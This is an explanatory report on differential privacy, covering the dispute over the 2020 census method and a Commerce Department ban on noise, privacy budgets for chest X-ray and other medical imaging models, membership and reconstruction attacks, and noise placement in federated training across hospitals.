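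Critics of the 2020 method disagree about what was wrong with it. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, wrote in April 2026 that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". Steven Ruggles, however, told The Center Square that the noise was so small that it left the data "virtually unaffected", and that the Bureau's claims about the danger of swapping were "laughably exaggerated". Measurements in districts and counties support Ruggles on the size of the errors, except for small places and small groups. If he is right on both points, the Bureau had little reason to adopt differential privacy, but accuracy was also a weak ground for the department's ban. According to APDU, even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concerns about the order.

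### The objection from the inventors of the method

Cynthia Dwork, one of the four inventors of differential privacy, published the best-known criticism of the order with six co-signatories, including John Abowd and Aloni Cohen. They argue that coarsening sacrifices detail and still fails to protect people. *An American privacy emergency* illustrates this with a fictional county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids publishing how many people any one firm employs, so the Bureau combines the firms in pairs before publishing.

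Suppose it publishes these totals (the numbers here are invented):

- beer-related firms in North Bend: 20 employees;
- beer-related firms in South Bend: 25;
- the two breweries: 32;
- the two firms that are publicly owned, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: 17.

Although each total covers two firms, anyone can work out the number of employees at each firm from the published figures alone. The totals for the breweries and the publicly owned firms add up to 49, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 25 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The totals then show that the North Bend bottler has 8, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 5. Adding noise to the totals would have prevented an exact answer.

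The example proves that an office cannot judge coarsened tables one at a time, but not that coarsening must fail. An office that checked all four totals together would notice the problem and could drop the last one. Dwork and her co-signatories therefore go too far when they write that, without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. But a census produces billions of statistics, and the more of them the Bureau has to check against each other, the more it may have to withhold. The Bureau's test of the 1980 suppression rules suggests that the loss would be large. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines came to a similar view a week after the order, arguing in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking tools away does not remove the trade-off.

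Dwork's group also attacks the motives behind the order, quoting a complaint from the Center for Renewing America that nobody could ascertain an individual's citizenship status from the census "so long as differential privacy is used". The complaint is revealing because section 9 forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader ascertain this. But the Center is an outside group, and its complaint does not establish why Lutnick signed the order. The department's stated reason is accuracy. Dwork's group further claims that the department bypassed legally required procedures, which is hard to assess because the post does not name them.

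The lack of consultation is easier to establish, because the department held no public comment period. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to federal agencies to ask whether they had enough technical evidence for the policy and had consulted enough experts. DSEP's 2021 process was not binding, but it did give users data to test and a month to reply.

### Policy decisions and statistical decisions

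The Data Foundation tries to resolve the dispute by separating value judgments from technical ones. It argues that accountable officials should decide openly how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable and how much accuracy the public should give up to reduce it. Statisticians should decide which method achieves a chosen level of risk with the least loss of usefulness. On this view, setting epsilon is a policy decision. The American Statistical Association has likewise called the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question".

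Michael Hawes, the Bureau official who chaired the Boston session, also said that finding the best balance is "inherently a policy decision", not a technical one, and that the order's purpose is to inform such decisions. Nick Hart, the Data Foundation's president, said from the audience that Bureau staff had long presented epsilon as technical. He called it one of the "masked decisions" in federal statistics.

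Hart's criticism is partly unfair, because the Bureau did in a sense treat epsilon as policy. Abowd and colleagues wrote in their account of the TopDown Algorithm that policymakers should choose the budget, and DSEP is by name a policy committee. But by policymakers the Bureau meant its own executives, whom the public had not chosen and could not remove, and they announced the result in a unit that few citizens could interpret. The Bureau described the benefits of a larger budget in terms of towns, tribes and districts, but it never told the public in comparable terms what risk it had accepted with an epsilon of 19.61.

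The order is also hard to defend under this distinction, which would have the Secretary decide how much risk the public should accept, or how accurate the tables must be, and leave the method to the statisticians. Lutnick instead prohibited a class of methods without setting a level of risk or a standard of accuracy. The Data Foundation reads the order generously, as a judgement that published values should not be altered, which would rule out adding noise. It admits that the boundary is ambiguous, since the law that lists the agencies' statistical duties also tells the agencies to choose appropriate methods.

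Under the ban, someone must still decide how wide an age band should be, or how many people must live in an area before the Bureau publishes its racial composition. Those thresholds trade accuracy against confidentiality, as epsilon did, but they lack a common unit for adding up the risk across tables. Hart lists what will replace that accounting among the questions the Bureau had not answered as of August. Congress has asked the White House budget office for rules that would classify data by sensitivity and require public risk assessments, but the office had not issued them by July.

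### Did the technical label make the choice easier to overturn?

Any answer is an inference, since nobody can rerun the history with epsilon presented differently. There are reasons to think the label did some harm. Lutnick had no predecessor's reasoning to rebut, because no Secretary had publicly defended a particular level of risk, and no formal procedure to undo, because no regulation contained the epsilon value. Few people outside the field understood what an epsilon of 19.61 protected, so opponents could describe the noise as something statisticians had done to the public's data, and hardly anyone could reply by naming the protection the public had received in return.

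The legal position counts against this theory. The Secretary would have had the same power over the Bureau if DSEP had called epsilon a policy choice from the start. Even if one Secretary had openly adopted a budget by administrative order, the next could have replaced it the same way. The scope of the ban also counts against the theory, because the ban covered swapping and synthetic data, which had no epsilon to mislabel, and methods at the Bureau of Economic Analysis that had never been part of the census debate.

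The label probably made the reversal easier politically and made no difference to whether the Secretary could order it. A regulation adopted after public comment would have been harder to reverse, because the department would have had to propose its repeal, answer objections and defend its reasons in court. A statute would have been harder still. But a regulation would also have been slow to change. Because there were no such formal rules, DSEP could raise the budget within two months of publishing the April 2021 data, after users found problems, and the Secretary could later overturn the committee's work with a single order.

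## Chest X-ray models trained with differential privacy

A smaller privacy budget makes a hospital's diagnostic model miss more disease and raise more false alarms, just as it made the Census Bureau's tables less accurate. These errors affect future patients, most of whom are not the people whose scans the budget protects. The trade-off is easiest to see when one team holds all the scans in a single dataset. In that setting, a chest X-ray model can keep most of its accuracy at an epsilon of 1 if it has already been trained on other chest X-rays.

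### Accuracy at budgets from 1 to 9

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2026) used 591,884 radiographs from five datasets in the United States, Germany, Spain and Vietnam. They trained networks to recognise collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, or none of these. They used DP-SGD, a training method that limits each image's influence and adds noise.

Developers rarely train a medical network from nothing. They usually start from a network that has already learned from another collection of images, a step called pretraining. The team compared five starting points:

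- random values, with no pretraining;
- ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs;
- DINOv3, a network that learned from about 1.7 billion web images without labels;
- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital;
- the same Boston X-rays, but with DP-SGD in the pretraining as well, at an epsilon of 7.93.

They then trained each network on each of the five datasets, once without differential privacy and once at each of four privacy budgets. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

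| Starting point | ε up to 1 | ε up to 3 | ε up to 6 | ε up to 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.639 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.668 | 0.701 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.846 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.857 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.871 |

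With the best starting point, raising epsilon from 1 to 9 improves AUROC by only about 0.01 but multiplies an attacker's worst-case odds by almost 3,000. Within this range, the starting point affects AUROC far more than the privacy budget does.

Removing the privacy protection adds another 0.04. Noise may not explain all of that gap, because the private runs differed in other ways, such as clipping gradients and training without the flipped and rotated copies of images used in the ordinary runs. The results therefore don't show how large epsilon would have to be to close the gap.

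The drop in AUROC from 0.871 to 0.821 is large enough to matter for patients. Averaged over the five labels and five datasets, the model with an epsilon of up to 1 missed 221 of every 1,000 positive cases, compared with 190 for the model trained without differential privacy. It also raised 279 false alarms per 1,000 negative cases, compared with 219.

### Why the pretraining images mattered so much

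The team tested whether the kind of pretraining images or the training objective (learning with or without labels) helps more under privacy. At an epsilon of up to 1, switching from labelled photographs to unlabelled web images raised AUROC by 0.064, while switching to labelled chest X-rays raised it by 0.153. Without privacy, the gains were only 0.012 and 0.026. The kind of images made the bigger difference in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and privacy setting, and the two features made an equal difference in the other.

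A good starting point helps so much under differential privacy because the network has to learn from very noisy updates. DP-SGD adds separate noise to each of this network's 49.5 million parameters. If the noise multiplier is 1, the total length of the noise in one update is about 7,000 times the clipping limit. The 128 images in a batch can together contribute at most 128 times the limit, so by this rough calculation the noise is at least 55 times longer than the signal. The network can still learn, because the noise points in random directions and partly cancels over thousands of updates, but a network that already recognises pneumonia has much less to learn. In 7 of the 100 private runs, the best model appeared after the first pass through the data, and all seven had started from networks pretrained on chest X-rays.

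Training fewer parameters also reduces the noise. The team used low-rank adaptation, freezing the network and training only about 2.2 million parameters, most of them in small added components. With the chest X-ray starting point and an epsilon of up to 1, this raised AUROC from 0.780 to 0.810 on the Stanford dataset and from 0.905 to 0.925 on the Vietnamese one, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to privacy.

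The comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of image from that of the task, because the networks pretrained on chest X-rays had already learned the same five labels that the team later tested. Those networks also used half the learning rate of the others in private training, and the team had no suitable network pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays. The result is good evidence for a hospital choosing among the available pretrained networks, but weaker evidence that images generally matter more than training objectives. The benefit of pretraining on chest X-rays also depends on how similar the X-rays are. When the team trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, which comes mostly from intensive care in Aachen, networks pretrained on labelled photographs did slightly better than those pretrained on chest X-rays at an epsilon of up to 1.

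The best models' privacy guarantee covers the images in the hospital's own dataset, but not the Boston X-rays used for pretraining. Private pretraining gives those X-rays a guarantee too, but lowers AUROC by about 0.05 at every budget. Its AUROC was still 0.040 higher than that of pretraining on web images at an epsilon of up to 1. A hospital that reports only the budget for its own training therefore leaves out the patients whose X-rays made that low budget workable.

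### Which patients lose accuracy

Clipping is one of two reasons to expect DP-SGD to reduce accuracy most for rare diseases and small groups. Suppose that gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 4, an ordinary image has a gradient of length 2, and an image of a rare disease, which the network gets badly wrong, has one of length 20. Clipping reduces the rare image's effect on the update from ten times that of the ordinary image to twice.

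The second reason is that the noise stays the same size however common a disease is. In a batch of 128 images, a finding present in half of all images appears in about 64, while a finding present in 1% appears in about one. The same noise obscures the rare finding much more, just as the same Census noise distorts a hamlet's count proportionally more than a town's.

The evidence is more mixed than this reasoning suggests. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) pretrained a smaller network on the Boston collection, then trained it on 153,502 X-rays from the Aachen hospital. They tested it on another 39,809 X-rays, which radiologists had labelled for eight diagnoses. The table shows AUROC by sex and age.

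| Patients | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 1.06 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.854 | 0.839 |
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.827 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
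| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.837 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.830 | 0.813 |

At an epsilon of 0.29, the model lost the least accuracy (0.052) on patients under 30, by far the smallest group, and the most (0.071) on patients in their seventies, the largest group. The researchers think young people's X-rays are easier to read because young patients cooperate better during the scan and have fewer other illnesses.

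The results for individual diseases also suggest that the loss in accuracy depends more on how hard a diagnosis is than on how rare it is. At an epsilon of 7.89, AUROC fell by 0.038 for congestion but by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung, although each appeared in about 3,300 test images. Across the eight diagnoses, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06). Diagnoses that were already hard without privacy tended to lose more, but that correlation was moderate (0.44) and eight diagnoses are too few to establish a rule. The least common diagnosis appeared in 6.5% of test images, so the study didn't measure the effect on a disease that affects one patient in a thousand.

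The same team found larger disparities in a small dataset of abdominal CT scans for detecting pancreatic cancer. They trained on 975 scans, one per patient, without pretraining. AUROC fell from 0.997 without differential privacy to 0.993 at an epsilon of 8, 0.956 at 1.06 and 0.868 at 0.29. At an epsilon of 0.29, the share of correct diagnoses among the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 percentage points below that of the comparison group. Without privacy, the difference was 0.3 points.

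The 2026 study broadly confirms the pattern for age on more datasets. Patients aged 70 and over were usually the worst-served group. With ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, the average gap between the best and worst age groups grew slightly under an epsilon of up to 1, from 0.039 to 0.044. With unlabelled web images, it grew from 0.050 to 0.062. With labelled photographs, it shrank from 0.066 to 0.062, but only because the model became worse for everyone, so a hospital that looked only at the gap could mistake a poor model for a fair one. The worst-served group averaged an AUROC of 0.613 with this pretraining, compared with 0.782 after pretraining on chest X-rays.

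Neither study reports results by race. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined how differential privacy affected different patient groups. One of the five, on speech disorders, found that differential privacy harmed some age groups disproportionately.

The clearest evidence that models lose small signals under differential privacy comes from liver scans. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline the liver and any tumours on only 131 CT scans. At an epsilon of 20, the overlap between its outlines and the reference outlines, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for the liver and from 0.28 to 0.06 for tumours. The network was poor at finding tumours even without privacy, but the noise made it practically useless for that task, though it could still find the liver.

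### Finding out who was in the training data

Patients accept a loss of accuracy from a privacy budget only if it protects someone from a real attack. The simplest attack is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's scan tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A successful attack reveals little about the image itself, but according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), it can reveal where the person received care. Membership in the Aachen dataset would suggest a stay in intensive care.

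Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured this risk in chest X-ray models without differential privacy. They trained small classifiers on top of existing networks, which they left unchanged. For each design, they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and tested how well an attacker could tell which half a patient was in.

With one network and the Stanford data, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a simple classifier and 0.907 against a larger one. The larger classifier was no better at diagnosis (0.766 compared with 0.772). At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 people outside the training data, the attack identified 2.9% of the training patients from the simple classifier and 12.4% from the larger one. A hospital can therefore remove much of the risk without making diagnosis less accurate by choosing a simpler model,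 before it considers a privacy budget.

Some patients can be badly exposed even when the average risk is low. In the least revealing design, the attack's average AUROC was 0.568, but for the most exposed 1% of patients it was about 0.725 or higher. Askari and Golnari found that patients with unusual scans tended to be more exposed, much as the Census attack worked best on people who differed from their neighbours. The risk is also likely to be higher at small hospitals, because models trained on few patients often memorise more, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

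Differential privacy limits this attack for every patient. For Gaussian noise, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) gives the limit as

attack AUROC ≤ Φ(μ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The parameter μ describes how far one record can shift the output, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If we treat a whole training run as one Gaussian release, which is an approximation, and set δ at 6 in a million, the limits are about 0.57 at an epsilon of 1, 0.69 at 3 and 0.88 at 8. An epsilon of 1 thus keeps the attack close to guessing, while an epsilon of 8 still permits a fairly reliable one.

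These limits apply to one image. For a patient with four images, slightly fewer than the average in the Aachen dataset, the limit at an epsilon of 1 rises from 0.57 to about 0.77. A hospital that wants to make membership hard to detect may therefore need a budget well below 1 per image.

The limit of 0.57 is still more useful than the 0.568 that Askari and Golnari measured, because their figure is only the average success of one attack.

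There is less evidence on how well these attacks work against medical models trained with a privacy budget. In several of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, noise made membership inference less successful even at moderate budgets, but in one study some attacks still succeeded when the noise was weak. Researchers rarely repeated an attack at several values of epsilon. A hospital can therefore look up roughly how much accuracy it would lose at an epsilon of 1, 3 or 9, but not how much protection it would gain against these attacks.

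### Rebuilding scans, and the case for a very large epsilon

Patients would probably worry more about an attacker who could rebuild their scans, and removing names would not fully protect them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which researchers easily matched different chest X-rays of the same person, so an attacker with one named X-ray could identify a rebuilt scan of the same patient.

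Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals can prevent reconstruction with far less noise than they need against membership inference. They trained networks from scratch on three datasets: RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images; HAM10000, with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions; and the 131 liver scans. In their preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), they describe three attackers:

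- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the image, but has an algorithm that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and must judge which has happened.
- The realistic attacker coordinates training across several hospitals and dishonestly changes the network and its settings to expose images, without having seen them.

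The team calculated upper limits on the success of the first two attacks and carried out the third. The table shows accuracy and the worst-case limit. For RadImageNet and HAM10000, accuracy is a correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the liver scans, it is the overlap score for tumours.

| ε | RadImageNet: accuracy | Worst-case limit | HAM10000: accuracy | Worst-case limit | Liver tumours: accuracy | Worst-case limit |
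|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.00% | 0.156 | 0.03% | 0.010 | 1.66% |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.04% | 0.375 | 1.22% | 0.030 | 17.96% |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 0.700 | 13.18% | 0.428 | 22.30% | 0.056 | 74.24% |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for RadImageNet) | 0.708 | 100% | 0.520 | 100% | 0.297 | 100% |
| No privacy | 0.718 | 100% | 0.517 | 100% | 0.284 | 100% |

The limits are much lower for the relaxed attacker. On HAM10000 at an epsilon of 20, for example, the limit falls from 22.30% to 0.78%. The realistic attacker rebuilt practically every image when the model was trained without differential privacy. At every privacy budget in the table, even an epsilon of a trillion, it rebuilt no images with a similarity score above 80%, the threshold for success.

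Epsilon grows much faster than the noise shrinks, so even an epsilon of a trillion can still offer some protection. For the attack on RadImageNet, the noise multiplier was 0.34 at an epsilon of 8, 0.267 at 32 and 0.054 at a trillion, so the noise at a trillion was about a sixth of the noise at 8.

So little noise can stop an attacker from reconstructing an image but not from detecting that it was used in training. Suppose that in a single update, an image's gradient has length C and is spread evenly over a million parameters. Each entry is then about C/1,000, while the noise on each entry is 0.054C, or 54 times larger, so an attacker trying to read the image from those entries sees almost nothing but noise. But an attacker who already has the image can calculate its gradient and check for that pattern across all million entries at once. The noise along that direction is still only 0.054C,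 while the signal is C, about 18 times larger, so the attacker can be almost certain that the image was used in the update.

A very large epsilon therefore removes protection against membership inference. Ziller and colleagues accept this because they think an attack by someone who already has the scan has very little practical relevance. Their view is reasonable for a general collection of X-rays from many hospitals, where membership reveals little, but less convincing for a dataset of patients with one stigmatised disease or from an intensive care unit.

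The evidence on reconstruction also has limits. The attack works on the updates that hospitals send during training, and it succeeded completely without differential privacy because the attacker could process one image at a time. With the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, it rebuilt fewer than 5% of images even without differential privacy. When one trusted team trains on pooled data, outsiders see only the finished model, so the fall from 100% to zero overstates how much protection the noise adds in that setting.

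Nothing guarantees that a better attack would fail. The worst-case limit on an attack's success at these budgets is 100%, so the only reassurance is that one kind of attack failed. The Census Bureau is in a similar position with its epsilon of 19.61, although that budget rules out some outcomes that an epsilon of a billion allows. Ziller and colleagues did find roughly where their attack begins to work. On the liver scans, it failed at an epsilon of a trillion but rebuilt 39% of images almost exactly at a thousand trillion.

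The team calls it negligent to train on sensitive data with no differential privacy at all, and recommends a very large budget if the only alternative is none. They also warn readers not to treat the results as permission to use any budget they like. Their advice is sound as a minimum precaution because a very large budget barely reduces accuracy, but an epsilon of a billion gives patients a very weak privacy guarantee.

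The case for budgets as large as an epsilon of a billion was strongest for small datasets, where an epsilon of 1 ruined the models that Ziller and colleagues trained from scratch. Newer results on pretraining weaken that case. The Vietnamese dataset has only 12,000 training X-rays, about as many images as HAM10000. On this dataset, the 2026 model with chest X-ray pretraining reached an AUROC of 0.905 at an epsilon of up to 1, compared with 0.943 without privacy. Ziller and colleagues had ruled out pretraining on non-public medical data because the model could leak those images too. Pretraining with differential privacy largely meets that objection and still gave an AUROC of 0.854. The tasks differ, and there may be no comparable pretrained model for liver tumours or rare scans. But a hospital that wants to read chest X-rays can now have a meaningful privacy guarantee with a moderate loss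 of accuracy, so it has much less reason to settle for an epsilon of a billion.

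## Training one model across several hospitals

When one team holds every scan, it can add all the noise and give every image the same privacy guarantee. Hospitals that keep their scans on site have to agree on who adds the noise and whom they trust with their model updates. With the data split this way, the same training settings protect patients at a large hospital far better than patients at a small one.

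### Where to add the noise

Noise can enter at four points between a hospital's training and the coordinator's average of the updates.

| Where the noise enters | Who could see an update without it | What the guarantee usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| In every training step at the hospital (DP-SGD) | Nobody outside the hospital | One image, or one patient if the hospital clips all of a patient's images together |
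| On the hospital's finished update, before it leaves | Nobody outside the hospital | The hospital's whole dataset |
| On the combined update, at the coordinator | The coordinator | The hospital's whole dataset |
| In shares, one per hospital, under secure aggregation | Nobody, unless hospitals collude | The hospital's whole dataset |

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but no single update. It reduces the noise that hospitals need when they don't trust the coordinator. Suppose four hospitals clip their updates to a length of C, and noise with a standard deviation of C in the total would protect them adequately. If they trust the coordinator, it can add that noise once. If they don't, each hospital has to add the full amount to its own update, and because the noise is independent, the standard deviation of the total is 2C. Under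 secure aggregation, each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of only C/2, so the total is C.

This saving depends on the hospitals not colluding. Three of the four could subtract their own updates and noise from the total, leaving the fourth's update protected by only C/2 of noise. Secure aggregation is useless with two hospitals, because either one can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. Hoang (2025) therefore tested it only with three or four hospitals in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*.

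Some hospitals may want to use encryption without adding noise. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) suggests that institutions may prefer homomorphic encryption, which lets the coordinator add up updates it cannot read. This removes the need to trust the coordinator without reducing the model's accuracy, but anyone who receives the finished model can still try to find out whose scans were used to train it.

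Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that when a hospital adds noise in every training step, its update already satisfies the privacy guarantee when it leaves the building. The hospital uses no more of its privacy budget by joining a federation than by training the same way alone, and averaging with other hospitals cancels part of the noise. In one of their experiments, on sensor data for recognising passing vehicles, training together gave sites better results than training alone when they trained with privacy, but worse results when they trained without it.

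### Why protecting a whole hospital costs so much

A guarantee for a hospital's whole dataset, including whether the hospital took part, is expensive because so few participants share the noise.

Suppose five hospitals take part in all of 50 rounds and want an epsilon of 8, with δ at one in 100,000. In the ρ accounting that the Census Bureau used, one update with a noise multiplier of σ uses 1/(2σ²), so the whole run uses

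ρ = 50 / (2σ²)

An epsilon of 8 allows a ρ of about 1.05, which requires a σ of about 4.9. After the coordinator divides the total by five, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.98C. The combined update often spans millions of parameters, but its total length is at most C, so the noise on a single parameter is about as large as the entire update can be. With 1,000 participants, the same guarantee would need noise of only 0.005C per parameter.

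Randomly sampling hospitals for each round could reduce the privacy loss, since an attacker would not know which ones took part. But Liu, Hu and colleagues note that in small federations all hospitals typically take part in every round. They also doubt that a hospital's participation is the right thing to protect, because the law may require hospitals to disclose it and patients are the ones who need privacy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) similarly suggests that each site's individual users may need a privacy guarantee where the sites are not a threat.

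Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, estimates that protecting whole sites in a five-site federation would give an epsilon of 100,000 to a million. That estimate must assume very little noise, because the formula gives an epsilon of about 34 over 50 rounds with the noise multiplier of 1.5 that Tertulino used for single records. But that much noise would ruin the model. Even though the network has only about 17,000 parameters, the noise in each combined update would be about 39 times as long as the longest possible update.

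### The same settings at a large and a small hospital

Protecting single images avoids this problem but creates another. The privacy loss from DP-SGD depends on how often training uses each image, and a small hospital uses each of its images more often. A common approximation for the loss is

μ ≈ (b/n) × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where b is the batch size, n the number of images at the hospital, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. The result, μ, is the measure of privacy loss that sets the limit on membership inference. The next table compares two hospitals that both use a σ of 1, batches of 100 images and 1,000 steps.

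| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an image enters a given batch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Average number of times training uses an image | 1 | 50 |
| μ | 0.04 | 2.07 |
| Highest possible AUROC of a membership attack | 0.51 | 0.93 |

An attacker could do little better than guess who was in the large hospital's data, but could identify the small hospital's patients fairly reliably. With δ at one in 100,000, the small hospital's μ corresponds to an epsilon of about 10. (The approximation tends to understate epsilon, so a hospital should use a privacy accountant for any guarantee it publishes.) *iGRAIL* (2026), which describes a federated system for healthcare, accordingly calculates epsilon from each site's sampling rate and number of training steps as well as the noise.

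To match the large hospital's μ of 0.04, the small hospital would have to raise its noise multiplier from 1 to 38. It could instead draw two images per step, which would match the large hospital's sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, but the same noise would then be spread over two images instead of a hundred.

The shared model might not get much worse. Federated averaging, the standard method, weights hospitals by their number of records, so the small hospital has a weight of 2%. If the two hospitals averaged their updates after every step, a multiplier of 38 at the small one would increase the noise in the combined update by about a quarter. But the model would learn almost nothing from the small hospital's patients, which matters if they differ from the large hospital's. As a compromise, a multiplier of 1.7 would add less noise and still halve the small hospital's μ to 1, which would lower the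 limit on the attack from 0.93 to 0.76.

Tertulino's benchmark shows the same inequality in a real dataset. It predicts in-hospital deaths from patient records, not images, and treats five care units in one American database as separate hospitals. All five used the same noise multiplier, but epsilon was 1.19 for the emergency department (374,252 admissions), 3.64 for a unit with 49,386 admissions, and between 8.75 and 9.12 for the three smallest units.

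The figures probably understate the risk to patients who died. Deaths were rare, so Tertulino added synthetic records of deaths to the training data of every unit except labour and delivery, which had only one death. Each synthetic record blends real ones, so one real patient can influence many training records, but each epsilon covers only one record.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from joining, although common settings give their patients the weakest protection. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis*, divided 7,232 chest X-rays among four simulated hospitals in the ratio 1:2:3:4. A model trained only on the smallest hospital's images diagnosed COVID-19 with an accuracy of 0.538, barely better than guessing, while the federated model reached 0.858. The largest hospital improved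 only from 0.852 to 0.858.

### Three studies, three meanings of epsilon

Published budgets for federated medical models range from 1 to 2,000, but the numbers do not measure the same thing.

In their main test of privacy, Wang and colleagues gave each of four simulated hospitals 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 200 normal ones. The network learned to classify from five examples of each kind, with noise added during training at each hospital. Accuracy was 0.817 at a privacy budget (epsilon) of 1, 0.843 at 4 and 0.857 at 16, compared with 0.871 without privacy protection. The margins of error were about 0.023, so the differences between neighbouring budgets are uncertain.

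Hoang trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in 3D brain scans, using 797 scans for development and 100 for testing. The scans came from many research sites, which Hoang grouped into two, three or four simulated hospitals, keeping each site's scans together. Each hospital added noise to its finished update. With two hospitals and fixed noise, accuracy was 55.2% at an epsilon of 100, 70.2% at 500 and 75.6% at 2,000. A model trained on pooled data without privacy protection reached 78.6%.

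In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) had a trusted coordinator add the noise. They trained a network to outline brain tumours on MRI scans of 1,251 patients from 33 institutions, with 4 to 171 patients each. At an epsilon of 1 per round, the overlap with experts' outlines was 0.64 for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye and 0.53 for the whole tumour. At 10 per round, the results approached those of the model without noise.

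| | Wang and colleagues | Hoang | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated epsilon | 1 to 16 | 100 to 2,000 | 1 and 10 |
| Period it covers | The whole training run | One of 100 rounds | One of 20 rounds |
| Where the noise enters | Training steps at each hospital | Each hospital's finished update | The combined update |
| Hospitals | 4 | 2 to 4 | 33, with six active per round |

Counting all 100 rounds instead of one raises Hoang's epsilon from 100 to 10,000 by simple addition. Even that is too low, because Hoang's adaptive method sets the noise with a textbook formula that holds only for epsilons below 1, a condition that Wang and colleagues state for their own version of the formula. At a stated epsilon of 100, the formula gives a noise multiplier of 0.048. The true epsilon for that much noise is about 300 for one round and about 22,000 over 100 rounds.

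However, Hoang's epsilon covers a hospital's whole dataset, which is a much stronger guarantee than protecting one image at the same epsilon. This is also why Hoang needed such large budgets with only two to four hospitals. Wang and colleagues clip the gradient of a small group of images, not of each image, and the same image can appear in many groups, so it is unclear what their epsilon covers. They set δ at one in 1,000, although each hospital had only 400 images. Their rule for choosing the noise contains an unspecified constant, so readers can't use it to check the stated epsilons.

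Khan and colleagues add up the privacy budgets of all 20 rounds and report totals of 20 and 200. These may be too high, because each institution took part in only about four rounds, and the other rounds did not use its patients' data. But they may also be too low, because the team simulated a neighbouring dataset to estimate how far the combined update could change. Differential privacy requires the largest possible change, which a simulation may miss.

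In Hoang's main result, the adaptive method reached 80.4% accuracy with a starting epsilon of 2,000 and beat fixed noise by about five to six percentage points at most privacy budgets. But the method raises epsilon during training and adds less noise to some parts of the network, so part of its advantage comes from weaker privacy. Hoang acknowledges this possibility but did not calculate the total privacy loss. The apparent improvement over the pooled model, from 78.6% to 80.4%, amounts to about two scans on a test set of 100.

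### When AUROC hides the cost

Even with a well-defined epsilon, a hospital can misjudge how much the noise harms a model's performance if it looks at only one measure of accuracy. In Tertulino's benchmark, AUROC hardly changed when the five units trained with DP-SGD, but other scores clearly fell.

| | Without privacy | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.255 | 0.215 |
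| F1 score | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Share of deaths the model flagged (recall) | 44.3% | 67.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Training time | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

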